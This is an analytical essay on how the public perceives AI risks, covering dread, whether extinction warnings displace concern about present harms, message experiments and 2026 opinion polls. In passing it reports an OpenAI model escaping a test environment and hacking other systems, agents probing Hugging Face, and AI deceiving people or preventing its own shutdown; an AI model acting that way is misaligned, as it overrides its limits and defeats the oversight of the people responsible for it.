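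Rogue AI is much like nuclear power, near the extreme of both dread and unfamiliarity. The hiring tool is involuntary, unfair and hard to observe, but nobody dies, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Deepfake fraud can be terrifying, but it resembles crimes that people already know. If dread affects perceptions of AI as it did for Slovic's hazards, people should see more risk in rogue AI than in the other two.

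The German ratings do not fit this prediction, since the public rated AI hiring decisions a bigger personal risk than the destruction of humanity, possibly because people do not dread an event they consider impossible. Loss of human control scored almost as high as hiring, at 57.2 against 58.0. Sunstein similarly observes that nobody dreads an attack by unicorns. If he is right, dread may have little effect on concern about AI catastrophe until people believe that one could happen, and a large effect afterwards. Dread would then widen the gap between believers and sceptics.

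### Driving instead of flying

Ratings record what people say about a danger, so they can't show whether dread changes what people do. The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from the months after 11 September 2001, when many Americans stopped flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reasoned that some of them would drive instead, which is more dangerous over the same distance. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), he estimated that there were about 350 extra deaths on American roads in the last three months of 2001, more than the number of people killed aboard the four hijacked planes. He later estimated about 1,500 extra road deaths in the twelve months after the attacks.

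Other researchers have disputed both the size of the increase and its cause. *Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (2009), by the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, controlled for weather and other factors and attributed as many as 2,300 road deaths to the attacks. But Jenny Su and colleagues found in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009) that the rise in deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs also rose. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Alejandro López-Rousseau found that Spaniards took fewer trains after the 2004 Madrid bombings, but road deaths did not increase.

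About 42,000 people died on US roads each year, so an extra 350 deaths in three months is an increase of roughly 3%. The estimates for the United States vary partly because an increase that small is sensitive to what a researcher assumes would have happened without the attacks. These studies also did not measure each traveller's dread. Some people may have driven to avoid long queues at airport security, and others may have thought, not unreasonably, that more hijackings were likely. Still, the sudden drop in flying is hard to explain without fear, and some people probably died because they drove instead.

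People could make the same kind of mistake with AI. If a hospital stopped using an accurate diagnostic program because its patients dreaded AI, and its doctors then missed more cancers, the patients would have traded a danger they feared for a familiar one that was worse. This example doesn't imply that it would be a mistake to restrict an AI system that was likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Is dread an error?

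Slovic argues that the public can have legitimate reasons for disagreeing with experts about risk. In his view, experts tend to count deaths, while ordinary people also care about whether those at risk agreed to it, can control it, and share it fairly. He calls the public's way of judging risk a "rival rationality". The argument has influenced policy. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed limits on arsenic in drinking water, it tested the effect of giving the risk 7% more weight because exposure was involuntary and uncontrollable.

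Sunstein thinks that the public is more often wrong about the facts. He cites a comparison from the late 1980s in which the public put radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents among its top health concerns, and the agency's own experts did not rank either. The experts gave high priority to indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, which the public ranked near the bottom. His case against Slovic's interpretation has several parts:

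- The researchers chose the qualities and asked people to rate them, so the bad ratings may be a result of people's fear and not its cause.
- The qualities fail to explain some of the rankings. Of 90 hazards, people ranked smoking 9th and marijuana 85th, although smoking is hardly less voluntary.
- To say that people dread a risk may just be another way of saying that they fear it, so dread cannot explain the fear.
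- Control and consent are matters of degree. A smoker may be unable to quit, and a commuter may have no way to get to work except by car.

Sunstein would replace the last two qualities with the questions of whether people know about a risk and how hard it is for them to avoid it. An applicant facing a biased hiring tool probably doesn't know that the employer uses it, and she could avoid it only by not applying. Most people could not avoid a rogue AI whatever they did, although many have now heard the warnings.

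He also draws on work by Howard Margolis, who argues that people overreact when they notice a danger but not the benefits of accepting it. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, which experts considered a small risk, but changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks. If Margolis is right, people who rely on AI should fear it less, whatever the actual risk.

Sunstein's objection about cause and effect is strong, but he accepts some of what Slovic defends. He agrees that governments may give special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, involve unusual suffering or fall mainly on children. He proposes asking people how many deaths each hazard causes and checking whether their errors explain their disagreement with experts. The studies of causes of death showed that people do make large errors, but they did not establish how much of people's fear comes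 from those errors and how much from their values.

Some qualities of a risk may justify weight beyond its expected loss, and others may not. Expected loss already includes the number of deaths, so someone who counts eight billion deaths and then adds extra weight because they would happen together may be counting the same thing twice. Extra weight can be justified on separate grounds, for instance because a society can recover from many small losses but not from one very large one. Expected loss leaves out consent and fairness, which are moral concerns. Present-harm advocates can appeal to both on behalf of a rejected job applicant, and catastrophe-focused advocates can do the same on behalf of everyone who never agreed to the development of a dangerous AI. Gut-level fear is not itself a reason to add weight, although it may lead people to look for one.

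The law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues, including Slovic, offer a third account in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of a later book by Sunstein. They argue that people tend to accept claims about danger that fit their cultural values. Someone who distrusts big business and cares about equality will believe that industry is poisoning the air, while someone who prizes individual freedom and enterprise will doubt it. Both sincerely think the facts support them. Kahan and colleagues conclude that a government that treats public fears as mere mistakes may be overruling citizens' values without admitting it.

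Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that values often influence beliefs through ordinary errors, such as trusting only people like oneself, and that a false belief about a danger remains false whatever values produced it. His reply is convincing when reliable figures exist, as they do for radon, but less so for AI catastrophe. Kahan's account also suggests that publishing more statistics about biased hiring tools may not lead people to agree, because those who already distrust employers will accept the figures more readily than those who don't.

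## Message experiments: does fear of catastrophe displace concern about present harms?

Many present-harm advocates worry that warnings about extinction make the public care less about biased hiring tools and wrongful arrests. According to this displacement hypothesis, concern about present harms falls as concern about AI catastrophe rises. If it is true, a frightening story about rogue AI could lead people to both overestimate the risk of catastrophe and underestimate present harms. Researchers have tested the hypothesis with message experiments.

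### The finite pool of worry

The hypothesis rests on what psychologists call the finite pool of worry. The idea is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when a new threat appears, they worry less about older ones. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, credit the idea to the psychologist Elke Weber and review the evidence for it, most of which is about climate change.

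Some early studies supported the idea that worry about one threat reduces worry about others. Concern about climate change seemed to fall in Britain and the United States during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear disaster in Japan, concern about some threats rose while concern about others fell. But a recession changes what people can afford, and someone who has just lost a job may play down climate change because the remedies look expensive.

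The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test, because a huge new worry arrived suddenly and had little to do with the climate. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average answer fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even after three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, compared with 33% for COVID-19. But people in the UK talked about it much less on Twitter, where the share of tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months.

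Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An earlier presentation of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported the same pattern for terrorism. Terrorism has no obvious connection with a virus, so it is less likely that worry about climate change held up only because people linked it with the pandemic.

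The evidence is mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek mention that during the pandemic, climate concern fell slightly in Norway but rose in several other European countries. They also describe survey experiments in which messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression produced less support for climate policies than messages about the climate alone. A competing threat may therefore weaken support for a policy even if people remain just as worried.

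The two AI concerns differ from these pairs because both are about the same technology. Someone who reads that AI might escape human control may come to distrust AI in general, including the software that screens job applicants. The affect heuristic would produce this kind of spillover, which is the opposite of displacement. But concerns about the same technology also compete more directly for the same reporters and regulators, so attention to one could still reduce attention to the other.

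### Three experiments with news headlines

The most direct test of displacement is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing the same across groups.

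Participants then judged existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up several things, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The next table shows how the existential headlines changed these judgements. With 69 preregistered hypotheses, some results would look statistically significant by luck. The adjusted p-values correct for this, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

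| Judgement | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
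| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not make them think it less capable of causing present harms. In the first study, the headlines also strengthened people's belief that AI could cause present harms, by about two-thirds as much as they strengthened the belief that it could cause a catastrophe, which looks like spillover. Whichever headlines participants read, they rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

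The only hint of displacement is a fall of 0.42 points in the judged impact of present harms in the second study. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may find a biased algorithm less significant by comparison. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment, and it did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one. Judging by its published p-value, the third study's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of roughly 0.16 on a ten-point scale. This is consistent with a slight displacement of judged impact, but not with the large one that critics of extinction warnings describe. Hoes was cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying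 that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Participants also rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as the impact of immediate ones. If they had been counting victims, they would probably have rated existential risks higher. Scope insensitivity could explain the similar ratings, and so could the upper limit of the ten-point scale.

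Participants could rate every danger highly in all three judgements because none required them to set priorities. Coleman and colleagues' surveys showed that such ratings are a poor guide to how people rank dangers. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that reading about one AI danger does not make people dismiss the other, but weaker evidence about which danger people would deal with first.

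### Newsrooms, budgets and legislatures

People may be able to take on a new worry without losing an old one, but newspaper space and parliamentary time are limited. If a newspaper sends its only AI reporter to a summit on extinction, she cannot spend that week investigating hiring software, even if her readers remain just as worried about it. Similarly, a foundation that moves a grant from a civil rights group to a biosecurity laboratory takes money from one concern to fund the other, whatever the public thinks. The pandemic studies suggest that displacement is most likely in these institutional choices, since attention fell while worry held steady.

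Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, which used five headlines and a questionnaire, cannot detect whether warnings of catastrophe displace concern about present harms in institutions. The participants did not have to divide a budget or set an agenda, and they answered soon after reading, whereas an editor or a senator hears warnings for years, often from lobbyists. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, accordingly treats the result as evidence against displacement in individuals and leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

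*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that while talk of extinction was growing, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and President Biden issued an executive order that covered current harms. The paper concludes that the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms is largely unsupported. These measures rule out the claim that fear of extinction stopped governments from acting on anything else, but they don't show how many more laws on present harms governments would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

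There are also signs that attention to AI harms has narrowed. For example, Bengio and colleagues left bias and privacy out of the 2026 edition of their safety review. This doesn't prove that fear of catastrophe reduced concern about present harms, because other bodies may cover those topics. A convincing test would track funders, newsrooms or committees over several years to see whether those that began working on catastrophic risk then cut their work on present harms more than similar bodies that did not.

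### Other trials of AI warnings

Longer warnings seem to have broader effects than headlines. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major societal harms. Afterwards, participants were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if views changed than if they didn't, were about 147,000 for society and about 37 for testing.

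The packet did not change how far participants expected AI to replace human workers. The data were seven times more probable if nothing had changed than if something had. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding, though expecting job losses is different from worrying about them. The result on loss of human control was inconclusive, which is surprising given what participants had read. But the researchers used different statements before and after the reading, which makes small changes hard to detect. They also had no untreated group to compare with the 97 participants.

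In their main experiment, the other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI that either did or did not attribute human qualities to it. In one version, participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think" and make decisions, while the other version referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording had little or no effect on participants' views. A text's content seems to affect people's views of AI more than whether it makes the software sound like a person, at least after a single reading.

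Campaigners have tested messages to find out what would make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling message in sets of four drawn from a pool of 18. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers, who work for advocacy and policy groups, want regulation that would reduce the risk of extinction, but they conclude that extinction is the wrong subject to open with.

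This method always ranks some message last, even if every message would persuade somebody, so the ranking does not show that extinction messages fail or that they reduce other concerns. It does cast doubt on the idea that vividness is enough to make a message persuasive. One of the mental health messages told a short story about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, and it scored so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme.

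A British trial reached a similar ranking with a stronger design. According to the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index with a maximum of 100, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. That could explain extinction's low score, since people can fear a future disaster without yet having anyone to be angry with. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as opinion.

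A real incident may persuade people who are unmoved by forecasts. In July 2026, the polling firm Engagious played a script about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals. The script cited warnings by Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which convinced the liberals fairly well but not the conservatives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that for the August groups, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped a closed test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. People who had previously regarded catastrophe as conjecture now found it plausible, and many began to mention films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

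Either the availability heuristic or sound reasoning could explain this change, since an actual escape is evidence that escapes can happen. Engagious had no control group and also changed other parts of the script, including adding a passage that acknowledged how much the risks sounded like a Hollywood film. Its most successful script began with jobs, privacy and harm to children and worked up to catastrophe. In the first round, the groups supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

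In another experiment, conducted in March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Zhang told Americans that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. People told 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those told 2060, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*.

None of these trials varied the stated probability of an AI catastrophe, so none can show whether frightened readers neglect that probability. Researchers could easily adapt Sunstein's arsenic experiment to test this. They could tell some participants that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and others that it is 10%, then give half of each group a plain description and the other half a vivid one. If vividness makes people neglect probability, the difference in concern between the 1% and 10% groups should be smaller among those who read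 the vivid description.

### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that AI trained on human writing may be better able to interpret human values.

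For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Kestin and Soares asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

The rise in the median makes the effect look bigger than it was. People chose between seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares recorded each answer as the midpoint of its band. The median could therefore jump by 20 points when the middle person moved up one band. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer at all. Those who had heard less about the subject moved more:

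| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The larger shift among newcomers fits two explanations. The talk may have given people new evidence, in which case newcomers had the most to learn, or it may have moved them with a frightening story that the others had already heard. People also reported their earlier exposure only after the event. Someone who found the talk eye-opening may have concluded that she must have known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the link between low exposure and a larger shift.

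If the organisers had randomly sent half the audience, as a control group, to a talk on another subject, they could have compared the two halves to see how much of the change came from the arguments about AI, and how much from answering the same question twice or wanting to please the speaker. To separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of vividness, they would have needed two versions of the talk with the same arguments, one dry and one dramatic. A follow-up some weeks later would also have been useful, because a story's effect may fade faster than an argument's.

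The audience was also unusual. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Their median estimate on arrival was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though the researchers were not asked to assume unimpeded development. The study also included no questions about present harms, so it provides no evidence on whether fear of catastrophe displaces concern about them.

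### Stories about one's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did use control groups. Its system aims to reduce psychological distance, which is how far off an event feels in time, place, likelihood or social closeness, by helping people write a story in which a distant risk affects their own lives. A participant first answers questions about her circumstances. One AI program then drafts the start of an event, another predicts how it would affect her, and a third turns this into a plot. She continues the story herself, while a fourth program suggests phrases she can accept or ignore.

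The researchers tested the system on two subjects, neither of which was AI. In the first experiment, with 1,007 participants, some wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. Others read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the system's advantage in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary.

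| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

An advantage of 0.36 would move an average person to about the 64th percentile of those who read the expert's story. The gain in closeness was nearly the same in both experiments, but the effect on policy attitudes differed, perhaps because Americans already had firmer views on science funding than on satellites. The first experiment also measured attitudes with two questions, while the second used seven questions that were more sensitive, so part of the difference may come from the questionnaire.

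People who knew little about science funding responded more strongly, as the newcomers at Harvard had. Their feeling of closeness rose by 0.55 relative to the expert's story, compared with 0.16 for everyone else. Random assignment here rules out the possibility that they would have changed anyway. But it does not isolate the effect of personalisation in the first experiment, because the expert's story described a girl whose cancer science had cured, while the participants wrote about care they could not get. The satellite experiment makes a fairer comparison, because both stories described the everyday effects of an attack.

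The personalised stories contained no information about how likely the events were. Participants who came to feel that a satellite attack was close had no new reason to expect one, yet their support for spending money on satellite security tended to rise. Unlike the Harvard study, this experiment separated vividness from evidence, and it shows that vividness alone can sometimes change what people want governments to do. It is unknown whether the same would happen with AI. People could easily write about an algorithm rejecting their own claim for benefits, but a personal story about extinction couldn't describe anything after the narrator's death.

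## Opinion surveys before and after the September 2026 warnings

Opinion polls measure what people already think, whereas message trials measure how they react to a text that researchers have chosen. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Its *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The first figure measures belief, and the second measures salience, which is how prominent an issue is in someone's mind.

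A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two issues, so only about 2% both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. That is about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue. About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI in their top two did not think extinction was likely, so they presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

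The poll doesn't show that these voters "don't care" about AI. A voter who ranks AI third looks the same in this poll as one who never thinks about it, and someone worried about losing work to AI may have chosen the economy. Still, the gap is large enough to need explaining.

### Why expecting extinction may not make AI a priority

Scope insensitivity may help explain why so few voters who think extinction likely make AI a top priority, but it can't be the main cause. If eight billion deaths feel only a little worse than a million, voters might rank extinction about level with healthcare and poverty instead of far ahead of them. But if voters picked their top two issues at random from a list of ten, 20% would pick AI, nearly three times the share among those who thought extinction likely. Coleman and colleagues also found that lessons in weighing large numbers left people's priorities almost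 unchanged.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, favours psychological distance as the explanation. He thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's impact in their own lives. In the poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the industries already most exposed to AI. Jain compares AI with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but they did not show how much this would hurt Republicans until it happened.

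Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults in March, found a similar pattern for jobs. Seventy percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. People may find it hard to imagine losing their own jobs. They may also be right on both counts, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs but nine workers in ten would keep theirs.

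Extinction may also seem far off. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an online study of 395 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. Someone who thinks AI will probably cause extinction, but only centuries from now, can consistently base their vote on healthcare. But an earlier date may not be enough to change people's priorities. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, an earlier date for job-threatening AI did not make people significantly more alarmed.

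Other voters may feel powerless over AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about a later poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver. He could easily picture self-driving trucks running on his local interstate day and night, and he brought up *The Terminator*. But he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Voters who feel this way have little reason to base their vote on AI, especially since few Americans in that poll thought either major party had an advantage in handling it.

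However, about eight in ten people in the same poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many of them must think the government could do something, even if they personally can't. Lack of control is also one of the qualities that make up dread, so it could make people fear AI more while ranking it lower as a political priority. Pollsters could test this by asking voters whether the government can do anything about AI, then checking whether those who say no rank it lower.

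The remaining possibility is that many of the 27% do not firmly believe what they told the pollster. Choosing "likely" takes a few seconds and commits a person to nothing. In March, 19% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they knew hardly anything about AI, and another 34% said "just some". Arguments about loss of control depend heavily on AI's ability to deceive people and to prevent its own shutdown. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found in its *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) that just under half of US adults could accurately assess the first ability, and fewer could assess the second.

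Weak belief would partly explain why expecting extinction made so little difference to voters' priorities. But people also neglect dangers they firmly believe in. A smoker may be certain that smoking kills and still worry more about the rent. Weak belief and distance in time could together explain most of the gap between voters' expectations and their priorities, but they predict different responses to a dramatic event. If the danger merely seems distant, the event should raise its priority among people who already believe in it, whereas if belief is weak, the event should also change how many people believe in it.

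### The warnings as a test of availability

In the second week of September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his accusation that Anthropic was "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading US companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

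Millions of people heard vivid warnings about AI catastrophe within a few days, without a comparable burst of news about biased hiring tools or voice-cloning fraud. If people judge risks by availability, or how easily examples come to mind, their estimates of catastrophe should have risen more than their estimates of present harms. This prediction holds whether the alarm spread through an availability cascade or people reacted to the warnings independently.

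But this test had no control group. Other AI news appeared at the same time, including reports that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face's systems two months before hacking them. The warnings also contained evidence, since learning that a senior safety researcher at a leading company puts the risk above 10% is a reason to raise one's own estimate, however memorable the news is. A rise in concern would therefore be consistent with availability but would not prove it. Finding out whether concern rose at all requires answers to the same question from before and after the warnings.

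### What people said in September and October

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news organisation POLITICO between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, with 17% calling it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Majorities of both Kamala Harris voters (70%) and Donald Trump voters (60%) saw at least a moderate risk. About half of respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

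Headlines such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described these answers as fear, and Landymore's title describes most Americans as "now terrified". But the answers concern the size of a risk, which someone can call moderate without feeling frightened. Many of The Argument's voters, after all, thought extinction likely but named other issues as more important. The "now" in Landymore's title also implies a change, which a single poll cannot show.

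Other polls soon followed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

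Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose human misuse and 33% chose autonomous agents, even though the recent warnings had been about AI that escapes human control. This is some evidence that people don't simply repeat the latest alarm. It doesn't show that they put present harms first, because human misuse includes both present harms, such as fraud, and possible catastrophes, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon.

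People in the AP-NORC poll were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Each person could rate both as very important, so the answers do not show which they would choose over the other.

### One question from before and after

Quinnipiac had asked people twice before whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives, in April 2025 and March 2026. Its September survey asked again:

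| Effect of AI on day-to-day life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points in the year before the warnings and then barely moved. The March survey had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September survey had a similar one, the margin for the difference between them is about 4.7 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. That range rules out a large rise in pessimism between March and late September, but not a small one.

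If fear of extinction pushed out concern about everyday harms, as the displacement hypothesis holds, the figure should have fallen. If that fear made people distrust AI in general, the figure should have risen. Neither effect was large enough to show clearly, though the two could have cancelled out, or a rise in September could have reversed a fall over the summer. The question is also a weak test of concern about catastrophe, since someone newly convinced that AI may end humanity in 2040 might still expect it to help with everyday tasks until then.

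Other repeated surveys suggest that attitudes had been worsening for some time before the September warnings. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten US adults told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup (2026) describes this as a cooling after two years of improving attitudes, especially among young adults. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Anyone who compared a September poll only with one from 2025 could therefore wrongly credit Coxon with a change that had already happened.

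A survey's publication date can mislead in the same way. On 20 October, Chapman University released its annual survey of American fears. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that AI had entered the ten greatest fears for the first time, with harm to the political process in third place and harm to the economy in seventh. But Chapman had collected the answers in the spring, months before Coxon resigned, so they are evidence about public opinion before the warnings.

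Chapman's ranking also seems hard to reconcile with The Argument's poll from about the same time, in which AI hardly featured among voters' top issues. The results probably differ because the surveys measured different things. People can fear something strongly without basing their vote on it, and Chapman asked separately about several effects of AI, whereas The Argument treated it as one issue. Chapman's respondents also did not say what they wanted the government to do first, although Marketplace's correspondent David Brancaccio calls the fear list a priority list for improving the world.

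### Different questions do not make a trend

Polls from 2026 contain several figures that look like measures of the same belief:

| What respondents said | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction because of AI is likely | May–June | 27% |
| The risk that AI destroys humanity is significant or almost certain | 13–15 September | 37% |
| That risk is at least moderate | 13–15 September | 63% |
| They are somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Published 30 September | 73% |

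The second and third rows come from the same people answering the same question, but they differ by 26 points depending on whether "moderate" counts. The last question sets an even lower bar, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably say she was concerned about it but would be wrong to call it likely. The difference between the first and last rows therefore doesn't show that fear of extinction almost tripled in four months.

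Even the increase from 27% to 37% may not be real, because the first figure covers registered voters and the second covers all adults. More importantly, a risk can be significant without being likely. Most people would call a 5% chance of dying in an operation significant but would still expect to survive. Concern about extinction may well have risen in September, but these polls cannot show whether it did or by how much.

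Questions about policy have the same problem. In the POLITICO poll, 48% agreed that AI was good enough and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue. Later that month, Quinnipiac offered four options. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in two weeks. Many people who back a pause when the alternative is to continue probably prefer a slowdown when a pollster offers one.

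Quinnipiac and Gallup asked similarly worded questions about whether AI does more harm than good, but their figures for 2026 were about 15 points apart. Quinnipiac asked about the future and about day-to-day life, and the survey methods also differ. The rise within each series is much better evidence of a change than any comparison between the two.

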